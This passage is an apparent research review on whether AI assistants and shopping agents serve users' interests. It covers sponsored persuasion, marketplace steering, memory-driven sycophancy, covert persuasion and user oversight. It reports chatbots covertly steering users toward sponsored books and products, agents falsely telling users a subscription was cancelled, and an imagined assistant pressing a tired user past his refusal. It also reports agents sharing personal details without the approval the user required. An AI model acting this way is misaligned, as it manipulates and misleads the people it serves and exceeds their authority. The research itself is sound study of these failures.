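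The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The labels barely helped, and the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. Readers can learn from a label that someone paid for a book's position, but not that the chatbot's whole description of the book is a sales pitch.

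Much of the chatbots' persuasion consisted of making the other books less appealing. They added caveats to those books and described them in a few flat words, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more. Chatbots also tailored their descriptions to the participant 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and this tailoring was also associated with more sponsored choices. Because the models picked their own tactics, these associations may not be causal. The chatbots knew only what a participant had told them in one short session, and the sponsored books were chosen at random. Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser able to match products to people could persuade even more effectively.

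After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the group that had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction and that people stood by their choices.

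This is somewhat reassuring, because the persuaded participants didn't clearly value their books less, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that they ended up worse off. But with about 400 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly seven points, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss. The chatbot had also just praised the book to participants, which makes their approval of it weaker evidence. Nobody measured whether people enjoyed reading the books they chose. Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but no more confident that the book suited them.

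### When the shop steers the agent

An agent with no sponsor can still shop on a site that has sponsors. For *CAVEAT* (2026), Li, Epperson and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests with one best answer, such as the cheapest product that meets a list of requirements. They ran each of 52 tasks on two versions of the site with the same products, prices and facts. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, fees that appear late, preselected extras and low-stock warnings. These techniques favoured a random set of products that never included the best one.

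Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of the neutral trials and 17.3% of the steered ones. Even the strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The agents had a complete statement of what the user wanted, so a better model of the user couldn't have prevented this drop.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that turning on all eight techniques at once makes this a stress test. Real shops may steer less. But sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the general store from 100% to 63.3%. In another test, the researchers moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot. The agent then looked at that product in all 60 trials, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. The human book buyers hardly responded to placement on a search page. The comparison is loose because choosing a novel is very different from finding the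 one right laptop, but it suggests that delegating shopping to an agent could make a sponsored slot more valuable to sellers.

The agents' main fault was that they stopped searching too soon. In a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of neutral trials but in none of the 50 steered trials, where it always bought an acceptable product from the first page. Agents also invented priorities. When a request gave two preferences equal weight, they usually bought the product that was best on the first preference mentioned, among the products they had seen. A good user model would help here, because it could supply the user's real priorities.

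Li and colleagues also got better results by changing the agent's software. They had the agent write down the request before browsing and gave it a tool to check its evidence before buying. This raised the success rate in the large steered store from 0% to 80%, compared with 13.3% for similar advice in the prompt. With Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, the success rate in the general store rose only to 4.2%, so people who run an agent at home for privacy may get less protection.

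### Leading questions

A sponsor can influence a recommendation even if the part of the system that makes the recommendation knows nothing about the sponsorship. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones with equally good battery life. Pair B is much more comfortable, while pair A costs $11 less and is much better on another quality, say sound. The assistant asks whether the customer cares more about comfort or battery life. A customer who cares mostly about comfort and one who cares mostly about sound both truthfully answer "comfort", and both get pair B. In the example's units, B is worth 0.801 to the comfort lover and A 0.530, but to the sound lover B is worth only 0.525 and A 0.760. Anyone who reads the conversation afterwards will find that the recommendation follows from the customer's answer.

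Li then tested 40 cases with simulated customers. GPT-6 Sol wrote the question, and the same model made the recommendation from a separate prompt that didn't reveal the sponsor. With neutral questions, customers got the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the question writer to stay helpful, but also that the platform would benefit from a sale, had no effect. Telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the rate to 70%, which harmed 12 of the 40 customers and helped none. The customers' preferences were invented, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't show whether any company uses it.

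An assistant that already had information showing the customer cared about sound would choose pair A without needing to ask. But an assistant designed to sell pair B could use the same information to decide which question to avoid.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme's revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August and that it had reached 89 countries by late October. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads may appear on the Free and cheap Go plans, but not on Plus or the business plans, or for accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. So far, the company has offered its personal agent, dots, on plans without ads.

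ChatGPT shows ads below the answer with a label. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads don't influence answers, and says it matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that those who only turn off personalisation still get ads based on the current topic. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not chats or memories.

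*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the system as running a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In such auctions, each ad's score is usually its bid times its estimated relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead. If a luggage shop bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a hotel bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5, the shop wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays 1.5/0.9, or about $1.67 a click. This protects users somewhat, since a less relevant advertiser has to bid more to win. But OpenAI also earns more when it knows the user better, because it can then find ads she is more likely to click.

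OpenAI's promise covers the answers. According to EconoTimes, the system that picks ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, which should keep advertisers' wishes out of the system prompt. But advertisers can still benefit from the user model through the ads below the answer. The rules have also kept changing. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August, and Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, reported a test of display ads in October. Salvi and colleagues recall that companies now experimenting with sponsored content once called chat advertising a "last resort".

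Other companies have made different choices. As of May 2026, Google sold ads in its AI search, and Microsoft sold them in its assistant and said it kept them separate from the unpaid response. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity had given up ads altogether. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users hadn't asked for. That pledge concerns Anthropic's own assistant, but a booking site that builds its assistant on Claude would write its own system prompt, which is the situation Wu and colleagues tested.

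### What deployed assistants have been shown to do

In the experiments with sponsored flights, books and questions, researchers gave models a commercial instruction. They did not observe ChatGPT changing an answer because of an ad. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, the best-known evidence on the other side, Tannenbaum (2026) argues that general assistants behave like a buyer's adviser. Among 279 first replies to purchase requests, from conversations between 2023 and 2025, 63 contained a phrase such as "best option", and none contained one such as "add to cart". In 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 383 prompts chosen to monitor brands. Its answers used phrases that pushed towards a transaction 9.52% of the time when the prompt mentioned buying or booking, and never when it only asked for a recommendation.

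This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's advice favours buyers. Counting phrases doesn't show whether the buyer got the right product, and it would miss the dull descriptions of rival books that accompanied many sponsored choices. The older conversations ended before ChatGPT had ads. Tannenbaum also works for a company with commercial ties to Javo, an agent that sells on merchants' websites, so the company could benefit from the idea that ChatGPT can't sell.

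Javo is a deployed product that sells to website visitors. Tannenbaum summarises a company-run trial on 100 websites, in which Javo turned 21.6% more of the visitors who engaged with it into customers than a general-purpose model with the same tools did. Javo openly works for the merchant, but a shopper used to a helpful assistant may not notice whose interests it serves.

The main evidence that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is still OpenAI's promise and its account of how the system works. Outsiders have started to study the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. To test the promise, researchers could randomly assign accounts to see ads or not, ask the same questions about flights and loans from every account, and compare the answers.

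## Do assistants keep serving the user's interests over weeks and months?

The experiments on steering and sponsorship mostly tested one purchase or one conversation. People may keep a personal agent for years, and an assistant that serves the woman flying to Chicago well in January could serve her badly by December. Its growing memory of her may alter its answers. She may want different things, or change how much she asks it to decide. The company may replace the underlying model while keeping everything it has stored about her. These changes often happen together, so researchers who only watch people use their assistants can't easily tell which change caused what they see.

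### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a study chatbot about 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

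Each model answered with no information about the user, then with a student's full chat history, and then with a short memory profile made from that history. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when context was added.

| Model | No context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 | +45 |
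| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| **GPT 4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| **GPT 5.1** | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile did more harm than the full history it came from, even though it contained less information about the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. Two other results fit this explanation. In the two models where the researchers could check, a more accurate picture of a student's personality wasn't associated with significantly more agreement. Three models also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, after reading machine-written conversations that had nothing to do with the user. GPT 5.1's results show that memory doesn't have to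 make a model more sycophantic.

Accuracy did matter when the topic was politics. Students rated how closely explanations of government policies matched their own views. Adding chat history made no significant difference on average. But when a model had a very accurate picture of a student's politics, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, than when it had none. A student who asks how a tax works may not want an explanation tailored to her political views.

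*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for advice. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a description of an invented user, including details such as age, job and personality. Another model compared each pair of answers, and a score of 50% would mean that the description made no difference. On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised answer offered more emotional validation in 65.8% of pairs and hedged more in 70%. But it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8%, which suggests that the models were more willing to question how users saw their problems when they knew something about them.

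In debates, the same kind of description weakened the models' independence. When a user declared strong disagreement, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the difference. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a debating partner can use them to find common ground.

They also ran ten-round arguments in which Qwen3 235B played both sides. In some of these, it had to defend a user's long-term goal against what the user wanted at that moment, as Alice's assistant does when she asks for a burger. It gave in more often as the rounds went on. A profile of the user made no significant difference, but it gave in significantly more when the arguments drew on the user's supposed personal experience.

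The two studies reached different results on moral blame. Kelley and Riedl used dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and found that personal information changed the tone of the answers but not how much responsibility the answers assigned to the user. One likely reason is that they did not instruct their models to personalise, though the two studies also used different models and users. Both studies compare answers with and without personal information, so neither shows how an assistant's behaviour changes as its memory grows over a year.

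### Using the wrong memory

An assistant can also bring up a true but irrelevant fact. It might remember that the woman failed chemistry at school and mention this when she asks about migraine tablets. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for such mistakes, giving them between 4 and 16 memories about each invented user. In 200 cases, it checked whether memories from one part of the user's life distorted an answer about another, and the median failure rate was 53%. Another 200 cases tested for sycophancy by pairing memories of the user's beliefs or self-image with a question that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate for these was 97.8%.

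The researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail, and a model failed a case if even one of its three answers was bad. A 97% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that real users get a sycophantic answer 97 times out of 100. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and remedies than for estimating everyday risk. Still, turning the memories off reduced sycophancy substantially, so the memories caused much of the problem.

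One remedy is to show the model only those memories that resemble the question. With a strict filter, the average failure rate from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But the filter achieved this mostly by withholding memories about the user, so the models also failed to use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%.

In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems with two models. Some questions had a factual answer that conflicted with something the user had once said. For example, a user might mention learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later ask whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of these questions correctly without memory, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26% and 36%.

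The benchmark also includes users who change their minds. DeepSeek followed an outdated preference in 16.3% of cases when it could read the whole conversation, and in 22% to 48.6% when it relied on a memory system, depending on the system. Models often answered incorrectly even when the memory system had retrieved the new preference. With Qwen, a system called A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. Another system, Mem0, led to a correct answer 53% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference, and 26% when it retrieved both. A user who stopped wanting window seats in March might therefore still get them in June, even though the assistant has stored her message. ChatGPT's memory wasn't one of the seven systems tested, and it may do better because it revises old entries.

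When the researchers challenged DeepSeek's answers by asking "Are you sure?", its average score fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how such errors might build up. In an imagined scene, a user tells an assistant late at night that he is too tired to finish a report. The assistant knows from earlier chats that he fears losing his job, so it treats his refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report, and keeps pressing until he gives in. Yao's account is theoretical and offers no data, but an assistant could plausibly override a user in this way, by giving more weight to what he has said in the past than to what he is saying now.

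### Three weeks of flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks to study how different assistants change their users. Some participants talked to a sycophantic assistant, others to a neutral one or to one that challenged them, and a fourth group had no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery could do the most harm there.

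People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant kept no memory between conversations. Both groups still preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group on a seven-point scale. People in that group also rated their satisfaction with real social contact lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they didn't spend significantly less time with other people.

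Over three weeks, the three kinds of assistant didn't differ measurably in their effect on emotional well-being, although users felt better after each conversation with the flattering one. The fall in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

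Giving people a choice of assistant may not help. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

People also act on what an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. According to the title of the paper on the trial, their well-being did not improve. A company that judged its assistant by how often users took its advice would have counted this as a success.

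Akbulut and colleagues ran their own trial to see what personalisation adds. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a description based on a long questionnaire. How competent and useful people found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. But five days is a short trial, and by the last session the version that used summaries had only four conversations to draw on.

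Another trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe also gave some participants an AI with access to their past chats. Those participants were more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. But they didn't find it more appealing, and their social and emotional health was no better.

### Asking the assistant to decide

Besides changing how people feel, long use may change what they ask for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) study personal questions that leave the judgement to the assistant, such as "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" They call this *oracle* use, which includes asking for a decision, an interpretation of someone's behaviour or a finished personal message. A user could instead ask how different people might see the boundary and then judge for herself.

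The researchers built a tool that labels a person's past messages and shares only the labels. Fifty-two Americans used it to donate data on 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's personal questions, the odds that a question was of the oracle type rose by about 40% a year. Oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghostwriting. But people sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests per person more than doubled annually.

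Developers replaced their models several times in those years, so the record can't show whether people became more willing to defer to assistants or the assistants became more worth consulting. The same is true of the rise in risky conversations with Claude during 2025.

The donors had a poor idea of their own habits. Before seeing the results, they said which kinds of request they made most often, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind. When an oracle role was among a person's top three, that person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles.

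After seeing their reports, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. Nineteen planned to rely less on AI as an oracle. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, only six leaned towards being told what to do. The rest wanted a balance, or help reaching their own conclusions.

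These answers come fairly close to a reflective preference, because people gave them after looking at their own records. But the donors were a small group willing to have years of private chats analysed. The tool also described the two styles as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people like to think they want to be told what to think. Nobody checked whether the donors later changed their habits. Some oracle requests are sensible, as when a tired person asks for a plan for the evening.

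Cheng and colleagues then reanalysed the three-week experiment on sycophantic advice, using 95,405 messages from 1,015 participants. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The assistant's manner therefore seems to affect how often people ask for a verdict, though agreeing and arguing had about the same effect. The trends over time didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.990), so there's no sign that flattery made people steadily more dependent.

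### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a familiar assistant that people talk to regularly can change their opinions. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

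Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to changes in support for a $1,500 monthly payment of 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) for the covert argument and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

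The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40% still hadn't seen one. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations,

which is still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Months of familiarity didn't make passing remarks very persuasive.

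This is good evidence against the fear that an assistant will slowly change its user's politics by dropping hints. It is weaker evidence about personal advice, because there the user brings up the subject herself, as the woman does with flights. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

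### When the provider replaces the model

The notes an assistant keeps about a user can outlast the model that wrote them. When a provider releases a new model, it can give that model the old one's notes. Users can also move their notes to another assistant. In the persuasion experiment, people who already used an AI asked it to write a handoff document so that the new chatbot could start with their preferences.

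Models may use the same memories very differently. PersistBench gave every model it tested identical memories. In 100 of its cases, the model needed a memory to answer well. The table shows how often four of the models failed.

| | Let an irrelevant memory intrude | Answered sycophantically | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 4% | 59% | 23% |
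| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

On these deliberately hard cases, someone whose provider replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 would have seen better results in every column, though part of the gain may come from GPT-5.2's high reasoning setting. Someone who moved the same memories from Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 3 Pro would still have had an assistant that used helpful memories well, but irrelevant ones would have affected its answers about three times as often. Replacing a model can also make an assistant worse almost overnight, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

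We can learn little from these comparisons about how a switch affects a particular person. Suppose the woman has taught her assistant that "cheapest" means the total price with a bag. The new model still has the note but may give it less weight, and she may not notice until she gets to the airport. A provider could measure such effects by keeping a random half of its users on the old model for a few more months and comparing how well each group's requests turned out.

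### Years of use, with goals recorded first

None of these studies recorded what people wanted, gave them an assistant, and checked years later whether they had got it. The experiments on users lasted between five days and about three months. The donated histories cover nearly four years, but nobody recorded the donors' goals at the start or how their lives went afterwards. The memory benchmarks mostly use invented users, for whom there are no real outcomes to measure.

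Researchers need to record people's goals at the start as well as ask them at the end whether they are satisfied. If Alice says after two years that she is happy with her diet, a researcher without a record of her original goal can't tell whether she reached it or changed it.

Small effects also require large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly

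n = 16 / d²

people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, about the size of the fall in social satisfaction, that is 400 people. For an effect of 0.034, it is about 14,000. Velez and colleagues detected their effect with 2,566 people in total, presumably because they had measured each person's opinion beforehand and could take it into account.

A large developer could run such a study more easily than a university. It could ask 30,000 volunteers in January what they want from the coming year, turn off the assistant's memory for a random half, and find out in December how much they had saved or how well they were sleeping. Both halves would have to use the same model throughout, or switch to a new one on the same day.

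## How can users check and correct an assistant that knows them well?

A user usually checks an assistant's work against her own idea of what she wanted. The more she relies on the assistant to tell her what she wants, the less she has to check against. In January, the woman flying to Chicago still looked at fares herself, so she might have noticed that the $260 seat didn't suit her. She may believe she likes legroom after a year in which the assistant has booked every trip and told her so each time.

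Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users can't verify whose interests an assistant serves, because they have no access to its training data or evaluations. A user who reads her own conversations one at a time is especially unlikely to notice a change that happened over months, while the developer could find it in data from many users.

### Correcting the assistant without words

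A user can try to correct a system by ignoring suggestions she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models the burden this places on her when the system maximises the time people spend with it. In the model, a rational part of the user decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long she stays.

Suppose tempting videos hold her for 20 minutes and useful ones for 5. If she opens every useful video, but a tempting one only with probability f, the system gains more from showing useful videos when

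20f < 5.

She therefore has to turn down tempting videos more than three-quarters of the time. She gives up some enjoyment with each refusal and gets better suggestions only later. Shirali proved that users can steer the system this way only if they plan far enough ahead; otherwise, the system steers them. They don't need to plan nearly as far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest.

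The model describes engagement-driven systems in general and includes no data from real users. An assistant that understands sentences should be easier to correct than such a system, but only if the user says something. If she silently accepts an upgrade because she is tired, the assistant may conclude that she likes upgrades.

### Do assistants ask?

An assistant can prevent some mistakes by asking before it acts. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on asking clarifying questions and on five other behaviours that the researchers think help people shape their own futures. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 user messages and another model, o3, marked the answers.

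| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking clarifying questions** | Asking when a request lacks crucial information | 12.8% |
| **Avoiding value manipulation** | Accepting a user's odd values, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers | 41.6% |
| **Correcting misinformation** | Pointing out a false claim in a long paragraph | 30.7% |
| **Deferring important decisions** | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 38.7% |
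| **Encouraging learning** | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| **Maintaining social boundaries** | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |

Twelve of the 20 models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell when the researchers added almost anything to the message, such as a word limit. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask more often.

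Users don't always want the behaviour that scores highly. Someone who knows that her request is vague may prefer a quick guess to a question. In the tests on important decisions, some users explain why they want the model to decide, and a model that agrees is penalised. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring choices are debatable. When they had 468 people mark 900 of the answers, individual raters agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). o3's ratings agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58.

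The six behaviours don't always occur together either. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on value manipulation, at 23.3%. An assistant may therefore ask good questions and still push its user towards conventional goals.

### Asking about the right thing

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on simulated users who had one to three preferences and revealed them only when a question touched on them. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. When users had three hidden preferences, the four small models satisfied about 90% of those with medical questions, but only 20% to 50% of those who wanted shopping advice.

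One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then whether the user wanted fine dining or casual places. Its third question, about dietary restrictions, revealed that the user avoided spice. Qwen2.5-7B asked which Indian regions, local dishes and festivals interested the user, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Starting with broad questions took less of the user's time.

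The models' most common errors were losing a preference they had already learned later in the conversation and applying it only partly in the final answer. An assistant that asks a good question may still not use the reply, so the user has to check the result.

Showing users a draft helped in a summarising task. Two models succeeded with 64% to 80% of simulated users who only answered questions, and with 80% to 100% of those who could also comment on a draft. Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real users would often make this effort. The simulated users also had a written list of their own preferences, which a person may lack after leaving her preferences to an assistant for a year.

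### How much attention does a faithful agent need?

An agent that asks before every step is safe but saves its user little work. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) therefore measured faithfulness and interruptions separately. Agents carried out errands for a simulated user, such as booking flights and ordering laptops. The user's standing instructions told them to choose the cheapest option that met her requirements, stay under a budget, ask before larger purchases, and report the price and any extras. The agents also had to ask before sharing two named personal details.

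To succeed, an agent had to buy the right thing, share only necessary details, stay within its authority and report truthfully. Liu counted a question as necessary if the user's preference was still open, the service needed a detail the user wanted to approve, or the price was above the user's approval threshold. The table compares some of the language models with simple programs that follow fixed rules.

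| Agent | Success | Unnecessary questions per errand | Necessary questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful program** | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| **Program that always asks** | 100% | 2.12 | 100% |
| **Program that never asks** | 51% | 0 | 0% |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 82% | 0.03 | 82% |
| **gpt-oss-120B** | 53% | 0.17 | 70% |
| **GLM-4.7-Flash** | 33% | 2.44 | 66% |
| **Qwen3.5-2B** | 12% | 2.84 | 23% |

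Across 17 open-weight models, the more faithful ones generally asked fewer unnecessary questions (correlation −0.67). Small models that kept repeating the same question accounted for part of this pattern, but it remained without the two models that did so most. A faithful agent therefore doesn't have to interrupt the user constantly, although none of these models matched the careful program.

The models often ignored plain instructions to ask. In 22% of ordinary errands, they submitted a personal detail that the user had asked to approve first. When the user's notes said that she hadn't decided on a requirement and wanted to be asked before booking, the models asked only 46% of the time. Liu told two models to ask when unsure, which raised success by 3 and 4 points, but these differences could be due to chance. When Liu gave them a checklist of the six things the benchmark measures, success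 rose by 9 and 5 points.

Forms caused more trouble than sponsored listings. When a website added two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the share of errands in which agents sent unnecessary details rose from 2.4% to 58%. A sponsored label raised purchases of the promoted option only from 11% to 12%. Liu suspects that having a clear rule for choosing may have protected the user, but didn't test this.

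Agents also gave false reports. In one set of tests, they tried to cancel a subscription on a website designed to talk them out of it. Of the 440 attempts that failed, 184 ended with the agent telling the user that the subscription was cancelled. The smallest model gave 108 of these false reports, but larger models gave them too. A user should therefore check the outcome somewhere other than the agent's message.

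The simulated user always answered correctly and never got tired of questions. Liu also tested no closed commercial models. The benchmark is still useful because it measures interruptions. Liu names LoyalAgent-Bench as the most similar in aim, since it tests whether agents leak exploitable information or fall for fake reviews, but it doesn't measure how often they bother the user.

### A list of goals the user can read

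If an assistant writes down what it thinks the user wants, she can correct one entry and prevent a series of bad bookings. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GOOD that keeps a list of the user's likely goals in ordinary words. If a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", her list might later include "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, including some she hasn't stated, and removes those that no longer fit.

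In one version, the model ranks possible sets of goals by comparing them in pairs and judging which is more likely, given the conversation. If a set has α points for wins and β for losses, its score is

α / (α + β).

A set with 8 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 0.8. The assistant acts on a set if its score is high enough and its uncertainty is low enough, and it can ask about the others.

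On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always picked the right goal when it was on the list. Asking a model directly for the most likely goal was right 59% to 63% of the time. But when a model also had to write the list, with no guarantee that it included the right goal, the method's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the alternatives. The harder problem is therefore getting the right goal onto the list, and a user could often supply it. For example, the woman knows about the lunch in Chicago even if nothing in her inbox mentions it.

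Nobody has shown that users would check and correct such an assistant well, since Ma and colleagues left human corrections to future work. They tested GOOD with simulated users on shopping, household and coding tasks, and at least one version matched or outperformed assistants without a list, at a slightly higher cost.

An editable list can also leave users relying on the assistant's account. A woman who has flown in extra-legroom seats six times may leave the entry "Prefers extra legroom" alone because it sounds plausible. If the entry also showed the six receipts behind it, she would probably remember that her employer had paid. She would also need to know that the list is complete, and ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, is not.

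### Reasons can support either choice

The user can also compare an assistant's reasons with her own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and read three AI advisers' answers to each of eight dilemmas.

One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, because friendships last longer when people don't overextend themselves.

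Participants most often wanted to consult the third adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. People evidently don't always want an adviser who agrees with them. But sharing their reasons wasn't enough to make an adviser more popular, since the first two gave different reasons for the same decision and were chosen about equally often. The researchers inferred the "favoured" decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the third adviser from the start.

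The third adviser lost its lead when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of those about who should draft a message, and 38% of those about who should act for them. These choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

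The dilemmas show that an assistant's reasons are a limited check on its decisions, because the same value can support opposite choices. Caring for a friend could justify either going to her party or staying home. An assistant that knows the woman's values could defend the $139 fare because it gets her to lunch with her friend, or the $260 seat because she will arrive rested enough to enjoy the company. Its reasons may help her catch a false premise, such as "you always pay for legroom", but a reason that appeals to her values doesn't show that the decision is right.

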